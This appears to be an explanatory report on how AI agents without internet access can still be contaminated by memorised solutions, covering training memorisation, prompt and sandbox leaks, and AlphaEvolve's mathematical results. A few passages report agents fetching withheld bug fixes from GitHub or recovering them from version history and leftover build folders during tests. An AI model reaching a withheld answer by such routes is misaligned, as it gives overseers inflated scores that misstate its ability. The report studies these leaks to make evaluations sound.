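# Whether AI agents without internet access can still be contaminated by memorised solutions

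## What does contamination mean, and what does going offline leave in place?

An AI test is contaminated when a problem's solution, or something close to it, was available to the model through training or during the test, so the score overstates what the model can work out. An agent without internet access can still be contaminated, because going offline stops it from looking up answers while it works but does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. If a published solution left a strong enough trace in those weights, the model can still produce it offline.

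### Models, agents and verifiers

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. During training, the developer gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Recall means producing a solution, or a decisive part of one, from what the weights stored during training. The training cutoff is the date after which no material entered the training data, so a result first published after the cutoff cannot be in the weights.

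*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark contamination as overlap between the training data and the test. The overlap may be an exact copy of a test item, a near-duplicate, or derivative content such as a page that explains the solution. This definition is narrower than the one above, which also counts what reaches the model during the test. Outsiders can rarely check for such overlap because most developers of leading models do not release their training data, even when they release the weights.

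An agent is a model joined to tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next one. The commands run in a sandbox, a closed computer set up for the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a programming set-up in which the agent edits files and runs tests in a sandbox with the network setting at "none". The agent is offline in the sense that its tools have no network connection during the test. The model itself usually runs on other machines, with all its weights in place.

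A verifier is a program that checks and scores a proposed solution. For programming tasks it is mostly a suite of tests. In mathematics, verifiers suit problems that ask for a construction, an explicit object that shows a bound can be reached. A standard example is circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A candidate is 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle, and a short program can confirm that the circles fit. The best published value at a given date is the record. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) lists a sum of 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, and 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Both are search agents, which use a language model to write programs, score them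 with a verifier, keep the best, and have the model change those again.

### How a solution reaches an agent

Going offline eliminates one source of contamination, looking up answers during the test, and this is worth doing. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that answers leaked on the web account for at least part of research agents' strong scores. In an audit of programming tasks in *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents fetched the project or the proposed fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, after the auditors had removed the fix from the local copy.

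The connection has to be physically absent; telling agents not to use it is not enough. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) left the connection in place so that its agents could install software, but switched off their web-search tool and told them in the prompt not to use the internet. No agent tried to install anything, and the paper concludes that properly isolating the sandbox would have been more robust.

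However well the isolation works, contamination can still come from other sources, most obviously the model's weights. BrowseComp is a test of hard questions for agents that browse the web. With all tools removed, the best model in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) still answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four tries. *Glasseek* (2026) reports a score of up to 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no web or local files, against an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open-weight models. Neither figure proves that a model memorised the test items, since broad general knowledge can also lead to an answer, as *LiveBrowseComp* notes. But the models reached these answers without retrieving anything. On new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools.

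The prompt is another route for contamination, and is easy to overlook because the experimenters write it themselves. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, 2.635. It also suggests using circles of varying sizes, with larger ones towards the centre, and names optimisation routines from a standard Python library. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with a bare one, holding the other settings fixed. All three runs with the default prompt reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, compared with one of the three runs with the bare prompt. Three runs per prompt is thin evidence, and the prompts differ in both the stated record and the hints, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

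Gideoni and colleagues make a common argument that good performance cannot come from memorised answers. Their runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training cutoff is January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve came out. This does rule out AlphaEvolve's own results being in the weights. But the default prompt supplies a number that agrees with AlphaEvolve's to three decimals, and a training cutoff doesn't protect against that. For their main comparisons they gave every system the same minimal prompt, which seems the right call.

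The files and software packages in the sandbox can also contain the solution. Programming tests usually take their tasks from real projects in which somebody has already fixed the bug, and copies of those projects often include the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the containers for SWE-bench, a widely used test of bug-fixing, and later those for its successor SWE-Bench Pro, included later versions of the code with the fix in them. During early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), a model retrieved the fix for one task from the project's version history with a single command, and on another task a model copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. The researchers then deleted the revealing history, the build folders and the installed copies of the target projects.

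The reference can also leak through something other than a file. *Avalon-M1* counts 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, most often in feedback text, tool results or error messages. An agent can receive all of these offline.

Agents do not always use a solution they find in the sandbox, so finding a leak there does not show how much of a score came from it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested this by planting solutions in three sets of tasks. On SWE-bench, agents came across the planted solution in 53.4% to 98.2% of runs, depending on the model, but acted on it in only 5.9% to 17.4%. The planted solutions raised the SWE-bench score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by one point, from 45.9% to 46.9%. They raised its score by 11.4 points on a set of command-line tasks, where agents used the solutions more often.

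Notes from earlier runs are the remaining route. *Organon* (2026) describes a search agent that keeps a memory for its later workers, the sub-agents that make individual attempts. On circle packing, this memory included the best solution itself, as a floor for later attempts. This is fine within one search, which is meant to build on earlier attempts. It becomes a problem when someone counts a later run as a fresh attempt, or when the notes come from a run that had a network connection. *Glasseek* lists access to previous agents' solution traces as one of five forms of answer leakage.

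### Offline is not closed-book

An offline agent has no internet connection, while a closed-book agent has no literature at all, either online or stored locally. Many offline agents are not closed-book. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open mathematical problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave their agent no network access but a local library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The agent could therefore still search much of what a mathematician would look for online.

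In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) had already run an offline agent with and without the same library of papers on 100 open conjectures about integer sequences, and found no effect on the number it resolved. This is little evidence about contamination, because the conjectures were open and the library should not have held their solutions. A local library might matter a great deal on problems with published answers.

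The difference between a model's score with a library and its closed-book score does not reliably measure the library's contribution. In one *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, six models could search a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. The models did worse than they had with no tools, and the average share of questions they answered correctly in at least one of four tries fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. Useless search results apparently led the models to abandon answers they would otherwise have given.

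A closed-book test also leaves the model's weights unchanged, along with any solutions memorised in them. Some researchers use such tests to isolate what the model has memorised. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that inspire new research. In its closed-book version, the model gets a research query and the new paper's title and abstract, and must name up to 30 prior papers without using tools. The result gives an idea of how much of the full agent's performance could come from memory.

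### What a model may have stored

"The model has seen the solution" can mean several different things. An old problem of Paul Erdős makes them easy to tell apart. It asks how small the largest member of a set of *n* whole numbers can be if no two different subsets have the same sum.

A model may have memorised the exact object a task asks for. For *n* = 4, the set {3, 5, 6, 7} works because its sixteen subset sums are all different. A model that has memorised these four numbers can submit them to the verifier without searching for a solution.

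It may instead have stored a formula or a short recipe. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, always have distinct subset sums. For *n* = 4 the largest member is 8, slightly worse than 7, but the recipe takes one line and works for every *n*. Changing *n* in a test therefore makes a stored list of numbers useless, but not a stored recipe.

The weights may instead hold only the method for finding the object. For circle packing, that method could be to choose the centres, compute the best radii for them with a standard optimiser, move the centres and repeat. Mathematicians know methods like this too, and it would be odd to call using them cheating. It becomes a problem mainly when somebody presents the method itself as the discovery.

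Or the model may have memorised only the record value. For the Erdős problem, the powers of two give a largest member of 0.5 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, while the best earlier bound that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, due to Bohman, is 0.22002 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. (GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has since shown that the constant can be made arbitrarily small.) Someone who remembers only 0.22002 knows that the powers of two are far from the best possible, but doesn't know a set that does better. A search agent can still use that value to decide whether to keep searching.

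The exact object and the recipe clearly count as contamination. The method and the bare value are borderline, and whether they count depends on what the experimenters say the agent achieved.

### From reproduction to research

Terence Tao makes a related point in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He complains that reports of AI successes often leave out, among other things, "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom describe degrees of contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, hence in the training data, and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can amount to legitimate research and is also how most human mathematics is done.

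People will disagree about the cases in the middle. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, writes that many of those solved by AI were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, was famous and had been the subject of numerous papers. He and Adamczewski warn that the solution to even a famous problem may turn out to be a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to judge.

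### Why claims of discovery are more exposed

An ordinary test score is an average. If ten items out of 500 are contaminated, the score is off by two percentage points at most, and the ranking of models may well survive. A claim of discovery usually rests on one object, and its novelty is the whole claim. If the model recalled the object, nothing is left of the discovery, although the object may still be useful to have. (*Glasseek* makes a similar allowance for search agents, where access to leaked answers may be acceptable in everyday use but spoils an evaluation.)

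The verifier can confirm that 26 circles do not overlap, but it cannot show whether the agent recalled the packing or found it. Matching the best known result is therefore weak evidence of ability, since recall would produce the same match. In *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026), the agent, Claude Opus 5, had standing instructions to reproduce known published values before searching for new ones. This is a sensible check on the software, but a recalled construction could also pass it.

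Beating the record is better evidence, because the improved object cannot be an exact copy of the stored one, though it could be a refined version of it. AlphaEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's packings differ by 0.00012 in the sum of the radii. A numerical optimiser starting from a good recalled arrangement might find an improvement that small without any new idea about where the circles should go.

Contamination also depends on whether a model's training data predates the published solution. Adamczewski points out that once somebody resolves a conjecture, the proof may enter the training data of future models, which could then reproduce it. The models he tested had cutoffs earlier than the first published proofs of the conjectures in his test, so they could not have learned those proofs, but a model trained a year later might have.

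## How do solutions get into a model's weights and come out again?

A published solution enters a model's weights as a by-product of ordinary training. Whether it comes out again depends on how often the text appeared in the training data, how large the model is and how the developer trained it afterwards. It also depends on how much of the solution the agent needs to remember, which can be very little if the agent has a verifier and a standard optimiser.

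### From a page of text to the weights

Developers cut training text into tokens, which are short words, parts of words or groups of digits. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training shifts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The loss, which measures the remaining error, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If a page on the Erdős problem about subset sums contains the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, training raises the probability of "7" after "3, 5, 6". Training works the same way whether the page holds general knowledge or the answer to a test question.

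One such shift is tiny, and later text pushes the weights in other directions, but the shifts add up when the same text is repeated. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which word-for-word reproduction grew with the logarithms of model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. Larger models also memorised text faster and forgot less of it during training.

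Lack of space in the weights rarely stops a model from memorising a single solution. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Other estimates collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) start at about 2 bits. At 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion weights can store almost 29 billion bits. A solution competes for that space with everything else in the training data, so whether the model memorises it depends mostly on how often it appears during training.

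### How many copies does it take?

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by contaminating models on purpose. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. Every model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, so extra copies replaced web text.

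With up to ten copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones, which can solve almost nothing at this size. At around 100 copies, which make up about 2% of the largest model's training data, the scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Either change brought the scores back to almost zero, so the models had memorised particular texts and learned no mathematics from them.

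A single copy lowered the loss but had no visible effect on the score. The researchers fitted a curve to the clean models' loss on the test set as training compute grows. The curve flattens out at 3.594, or a probability of about 3% for the right token. Almost all the models that had seen one copy were below that limit. By this measure, one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would, although this claim rests on extrapolating from five small models to infinite compute. With 316 copies, the fitted limit was 0.0347, or a probability of about 97% per token.

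Even 97% is not enough for a long text, because the model has to get every token right in turn. At 99% per token, a model recites 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. Real models do somewhat better than this because, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, they usually become more confident in a memorised text as they go along. In the most contaminated models, length hardly mattered, provided the model always chose its most probable token. When tokens were chosen more randomly, at temperature 1, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination, but only by half with few copies.

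It is hard to know where real models fall on this scale. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 MATH problems. Of the 346 problems long enough to supply a passage, 183 had theirs in the data, typically three times. Three copies made no difference to the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' models, but those models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn that the thresholds may shift with model size. A model that can already do some mathematics may also benefit more from a few copies than one that can do none.

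### Later training can bury a trace or bring it back

Schaeffer and colleagues also continued training with fresh web text, up to sixteen times the original amount. This lowered the test-set loss for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the copies of the test set. The number of copies at which further training began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for the model with 93 million weights. They interpret this to mean that larger models lose their advantage more easily. But the larger model also got more fresh text, because the budget grows with the number of weights, so dilution alone could explain part of the difference.

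Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of the task. When the researchers fine-tuned on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on the test problems fell for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of those test problems and rose for models that had trained on more. Apparently the heavily contaminated models learned some general mathematics, but forgetting memorised text raised their loss by more than this learning lowered it.

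A trace of contamination may remain in a model's weights even when it seems to have gone. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of two test sets, one of school mathematics and one of short Python programs. Scores on these tests jumped when the model was trained on the copies, then fell to about the level of the clean version by the end of training.

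Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the same clean data, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and favours those that earn a reward. The contaminated versions pulled ahead again, by more than two percentage points in nearly every case and by up to four. After fine-tuning, they did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on similar tests that had not leaked, so some of what the model learned from the copies was more generally useful. The gaps are modest, and the error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Still, nearly every model in use has had this kind of further training, so checking a model only before that stage can miss contamination.

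### Completing half a question

A model that has memorised a test problem may be able to reproduce the rest of it from the beginning alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. They gave each model the first part of a problem as plain text and let it continue. One problem was to find how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which doesn't mention 2<sup>24</sup>. It supplied the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7.

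Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than both models, neither model completed any, and Qwen's share of correct answers fell to 2%. If Qwen were simply good at guessing how competition problems continue, it should have done better on the new ones.

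The format of the prompt also matters. When the researchers wrapped the same truncated problems in Qwen's usual chat format, the share of correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%, even though the weights were identical. A model that doesn't reproduce a memorised text in one set-up can therefore still reproduce it in another.

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. They found that much of the rise only brought the model back to what it could already do without the chat format. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. They concluded that the training had brought out memorised answers to MATH-500 problems.

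Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, shows the same pattern before its final training. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the problems from 60% of the text, while the finished version completed 7.4%. Anand has since checked how often this kind of test raises a false alarm, using seven open models and 60 recent competition problems. No model completed any of them exactly from 40% or 60% of the text, which supports the original figure for Qwen2.5. From 80%, the rate was 8.6%, because often only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" is missing.

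Anand also tested two models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models. They show almost none of the word-for-word recall of the model family they came from. The completion test cannot show whether the fine-tuning removed the memorised solutions or only stopped the models from reciting them. Given Kocyigit and Yildirim's results, it would be unwise to assume that the solutions were removed.

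### Answering with no tools at all

Agents that research questions on the web give more direct evidence, because experimenters can take their tools away. The 44.5% score on BrowseComp without tools came from MiniMax M2.5, one of six models that Fan and colleagues tested without tools on four benchmarks for *LiveBrowseComp*. The share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of four tries ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%, though counting the best of four tries is generous.

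MiniMax M2.5's score also fell the most, to 8.0%, when it could search only a library without the supporting documents. Kimi K2.6's score fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. Differences between the prompts may explain part of these drops. The prompt for the test without tools instructed the model to commit to its best guess, while the study's standard search prompt instructs it to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

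Search records show that memory enters the work even when the tools function normally. In every model, more than half of the search queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When the models found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. So an agent on BrowseComp often starts from a guess and then searches for confirmation.

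With tools, the models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% on the study's 335 questions about recent facts, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. They could hardly ever answer the new questions from memory. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the models' lower scores are probably not just due to the new questions being harder to research. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the new questions, behind DeepSeek V3.2, which was last among the open models on BrowseComp.

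The researchers filtered out widely reported events, so the new questions are obscure as well as recent. The near-zero scores therefore don't isolate the effect of recency. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another test built on fresh knowledge, reports scores of up to almost 11% without tools. Models can evidently still answer some questions about new facts with a well-informed guess.

### How much must a model remember to pack 26 circles?

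In all these tests, the model has to produce the answer itself. A search agent working on a construction is in a much better position, as the circle-packing problem shows.

A packing of 26 circles consists of 78 numbers, but the best values for the 26 radii can be computed from the centres. Once the centres are fixed, the distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* between any two of them is known. The radii must satisfy *r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *d<sub>ij</sub>* for each of the 325 pairs, and no radius may exceed the distance from its centre to the nearest side of the square. These constraints are linear in the radii, and so is the sum to maximise, so finding the best radii is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly and quickly. A program in *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) uses this method to find the best radii for any set of centres.

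That leaves 52 coordinates. At ten digits each, they total 520 digits, or about 1,730 bits, since a decimal digit carries about 3.32 bits. Storing them would take fewer than 500 weights, by the estimate of Morris and colleagues. Reciting them is harder. If each digit were one token and the model had a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would recite all 520 correctly about once in 190 attempts.

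But an agent needs far fewer than ten digits. Rounding the coordinates to four digits moves each centre by at most 0.00007. The circles still fit if every radius shrinks by the same amount, which lowers the sum of the radii by less than 0.002 (26 × 0.00007). So four digits for each of the 52 coordinates, 208 digits or about 690 bits in total, are enough for a packing within 0.002 of the original.

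An optimiser can recover the rest. A standard routine, such as SLSQP in the Python library SciPy, adjusts the circles' centres and radii together in small steps that increase the sum of the radii. It stops at a local optimum, a packing that no small movement can improve. Starting points in the same region lead to the same local optimum, to as many digits as the computer carries. The agent therefore only has to start in the right region, and it may be enough to know the number of rows, the number of circles in each row, and roughly where the small ones go.

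Search agents have written programs for this problem that look much like this. One in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) stores no coordinates; it arranges the circles in staggered rows of 5, 6, 5, 5 and 5 and passes them to an optimiser. One in *EvoDuet* (2026) starts from various six-row layouts, computes the radii by linear programming and refines everything with SLSQP. It reaches 2.635983, which matches its target, the best published value. The EvoDuet system can search the web, so this example shows how well the method works, not what a model recalls offline.

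Finding the right region can take some luck. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) worked on 29 circles. Starting from a regular hexagonal layout, its optimiser kept arriving at a sum of 2.8369. The agent then tried 100 small random shifts of that layout, and one led to 2.8427, the best value it found.

The verifier scores each attempt, so the agent can try many starting points and keep the best. If the candidates are equally likely, each bit of information the agent lacks doubles the number it has to try. A hundred attempts make up for about seven missing bits, and a million for about twenty. A hazy memory of the layout narrows the candidates, and the agent can test the remaining ones with little compute. Remembering a layout is one way to get a better search space, and Gideoni and colleagues found that the choice of search space affected results on mathematical bounds far more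 than the choice of search algorithm.

A training cutoff is weaker protection than it seems for problems like this. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the best known sum before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, set in 2012. A model that finished training before AlphaEvolve came out may still have stored that older layout. Whether an optimiser would reach the newer record from it depends on whether the two layouts lie in the same region.

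However, if a rough layout is enough, an agent may well come up with one without having seen any published packing, since staggered rows are an obvious thing to try. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B got to within 0.2% of the target value in 512 calls by repeatedly revising its own program. It came to use SciPy's optimiser, which its prompt did not mention. Llama 3.1-8B stayed about 16% short with the same procedure. Reaching the record on this problem is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembered the packing.

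### Constructions that fit on one line

Some constructions are short enough for a model to store whole. Heisenberg's uncertainty inequality limits how concentrated a function can be at the same time as its Fourier transform, which describes the function's frequencies. The Gaussian e<sup>−π*x*²</sup>, which reaches this limit, takes only a few tokens to write and appears in many textbooks. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will get a ten-token formula right about nine times out of ten.

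Number theory has similar examples. One task is to join some pairs among 17 points so that no four points are all joined to one another and no four are all unjoined. Listing a solution pair by pair takes 136 bits, one for each pair, but a rule can specify one without the list. If the points are numbered from 0 to 16, the rule joins two of them when their difference is 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 or 16. These are the nonzero quadratic residues modulo 17, which are the nonzero remainders that square numbers leave on division by 17.

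An optimiser can't refine this graph as it can a packing, because each pair of vertices is either joined or not. But partial recall can still be enough. An agent that remembers only "squares modulo a prime" can try the suitable primes 5, 13, 17, 29 and 37 in turn and use the verifier to find that 17 is the largest that works.

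## What have mathematical search agents done on problems with published answers?

Mathematical search agents often propose a published optimum within their first few attempts, which is hard to explain unless they recalled it. On other problems, they miss published constructions or match a record more through an optimiser than through memory. Much of the evidence comes from AlphaEvolve because the mathematicians who tested it reported matches and failures as well as new records.

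### AlphaEvolve and its 67 problems

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May. Like other search agents, it repeatedly rewrites its best-scoring programs. The user supplies the verifier and a simple starting program, and can add advice for the language model.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, each program is a search routine with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. In generaliser mode, a program must produce constructions for many problem sizes, and the verifier averages the scores. Memory can help in both modes, because the model can write a search routine using an optimisation method it remembers, or recall a formula that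 works for every size.

A team that included Terence Tao tested AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems from the literature. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. A better solution can't be an exact copy of a published one, so the 36 matches are the main cases in which AlphaEvolve might have recalled the answer.

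DeepMind's first publication on AlphaEvolve left out the problems where the system only matched the best known solution. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, complained that DeepMind had stated only the 13 problems with improved solutions, out of more than 50. He also wanted to know how many attempts and how much human time each result took. Davis doesn't discuss memorisation, but the omission matters here because nobody can check unpublished matches for recall. The later paper describes all 67 problems, including those the team tried only briefly.

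### Answers that came back almost at once

The Hausdorff–Young inequality limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be relative to the function itself. A Gaussian reaches this limit for every value of the inequality's exponent *p*, which lies between 1 and 2. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that maximises the ratio, using several values of *p* and prompts with varying amounts of background. It proposed a Gaussian every time, either immediately or after one or two rounds. They take this as a sign that the model recognised the ratio and recalled the inequality.

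A Gaussian is a natural first guess, so this is fairly weak evidence of recall. The result for the related Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality is stronger evidence. In the case the team tested, the best function is 1/(cosh *x*)<sup>2/(*p*−2)</sup>, and AlphaEvolve proposed the correct form in at most two rounds. An ordinary optimiser would have returned a list of numbers close to the curve, without the formula.

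Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) reports that when a problem was well known enough to be in the training data, AlphaEvolve often came up with an optimal or nearly optimal solution almost at once. When the answer was a Gaussian, the team had to disguise the problem heavily before AlphaEvolve tried anything else.

Disguising a problem did not always stop AlphaEvolve from quickly finding the known answer. In the block-stacking problem, identical blocks lean out over the edge of a table, and the greatest overhang for *n* blocks is half the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*. The team gave AlphaEvolve only a scoring function, with no mention of blocks, but it still found the correct form of the solution within one or two rounds. In its notes, it first derived a recurrence from the constraints and a round later rewrote it using harmonic numbers. This looks like a real derivation,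 though familiarity with the answer may have guided it.

In a harder test, the team also hid the scoring function and told AlphaEvolve only that it was related to number theory. The underlying problem was to find a lower bound on the number of primes. AlphaEvolve came up with the Möbius function, a standard function in number theory and the right ingredient here. But recalling the ingredient was not enough to reproduce the published result, a classical bound by Sylvester that scores 0.9926. AlphaEvolve's final score was 0.938.

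Recall failed more completely on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. The best constant, (11 + √61)/12 or about 1.5675, is in the literature, but the team posed an equivalent problem about overlapping intervals, and the model did not seem to connect it with the published results. Search mode reached 1.5080. Generaliser mode stopped at 1.5 until the team added hints, some of them from a published construction, and then reached about 1.533. The new wording may have hidden the connection, but the answer is also harder to store because simple functions such as Gaussians don't reach the best constant.

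Publication alone doesn't mean that a model will produce the answer, as AlphaEvolve failed to reproduce some published constructions, even short ones. One problem asks for sets of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. The best known construction uses all lists of *N* non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most *N*/2, and it gives an exponent of 1.2715 as *N* grows. That construction fits on one line, but AlphaEvolve only reached about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. The Erdős discrepancy problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every *d*th term stays between −2 and 2, for every *d*. AlphaEvolve reached length 200, or 380 with a hint, while the known maximum is 1,160.

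Guessing Gaussians also led to new results. On the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which concerns the entropy of pairs of random variables, AlphaEvolve began with discrete versions of the Gaussian and slightly improved the published bounds. The shape of these distributions then helped Tao prove a theorem about how the bounds behave. The model was applying a familiar pattern to a question with no published answer, as mathematicians ordinarily do.

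A match to many digits often isn't copying, because an optimiser that reaches the same optimum will produce the same digits. One of the 67 problems is to find the polyhedron of largest volume with a given number of corners on a sphere. AlphaEvolve matched about the first 60 entries in an online table to all 13 digits and improved none of them. It also matched the lowest known energy for 306 electrical charges on a sphere, and it is hard to believe that a model recited the positions of 306 points.

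### A construction that Bukh and Chao had already published

The clearest case of suspected recall concerns Kakeya sets over finite fields. For a prime *p*, the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 form a finite field under arithmetic modulo *p*. Four coordinates from this field give a space of *p*<sup>4</sup> points, in which each line has *p* points. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The team used generaliser mode and scored each program on many large primes.

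In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found the known optimum, which uses quadratic residues. In three, it found sets of *p*<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7*p*<sup>2</sup>/8 − 1/8 points for primes *p* that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The best published bound had the same two leading terms and an unspecified error of order *p*, so the improvement was tiny. Deep Think, another Google system, found a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, converted it into a computer-checkable form.

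In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's sets had *p*<sup>4</sup>/8 + 19*p*<sup>3</sup>/32 + 11*p*<sup>2</sup>/16 points, plus an error of order *p*<sup>3/2</sup>. The team initially thought this noticeably improved on the literature, but then discovered that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction. After a simple change of variables, the two constructions agree exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace and are fairly similar inside it. The subspace contains 1/*p* of the points, so for *p* = 101 they agree exactly on about 99% of the space. In five dimensions, the two leading terms again matched Bukh and Chao's, and AlphaEvolve refined the smaller ones.

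Georgiev and colleagues call this a great example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure, especially since nobody had given it the paper by Bukh and Chao. But the underlying model could still have seen the paper in training. Tao, replying to a reader under his post, is more cautious. He leaves open whether the tool used the paper directly, discovered the construction independently, or started with ideas from this or similar literature and optimised them into something very close to it.

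Independent discovery is plausible, because quadratic residues already give the optimum in two dimensions and the verifier rewards each step towards a good extension. Direct use would explain the close match. Indirect influence fits both facts, but partly because it could fit many different results. Rerunning the experiment with a model trained before Bukh and Chao's paper came out would test direct use, but nobody seems to have done this.

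The reader had asked how anyone could be sure that the model had not seen the relevant methods. Tao replied that several constructions beat the best in the literature, and that the team is quite confident these did not come from the training data. This is a good argument against the model having copied a whole solution, but it doesn't rule out a remembered starting point. It also depends on knowing the literature, since the Kakeya construction looked like a new record until the team found the earlier paper.

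A similar thing happened with an uncertainty inequality about where a function and its Fourier transform last change sign. Gideoni and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's upper bound of 0.3521 as an improvement on 0.3523, and report that a better formulation lowered it to 0.3482. A smaller upper bound is better, and Georgiev and colleagues cite one of 0.32831 from earlier literature, so none of the three values was a record. There is no sign of recall here, since recall would if anything have produced a better bound, but the case shows how easily experts can misjudge what is new.

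### What a target value gives away

The team also saw one sentence in the prompt change what AlphaEvolve could find. A Nikodym set is a set such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is again to make the set small. The experiment used two dimensions and fields whose size *q* is the square of a prime. Published sets for this case have about *q*<sup>2</sup> − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points.

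Without hints, AlphaEvolve only found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The team then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that a set of size *q*<sup>2</sup> − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> + O(*q* log *q*) was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, and eventually found several different constructions of the stated size. For *q* = 101<sup>2</sup>, *q*<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000, so, ignoring constant factors, the hint allowed AlphaEvolve to leave out about eleven times as many points.

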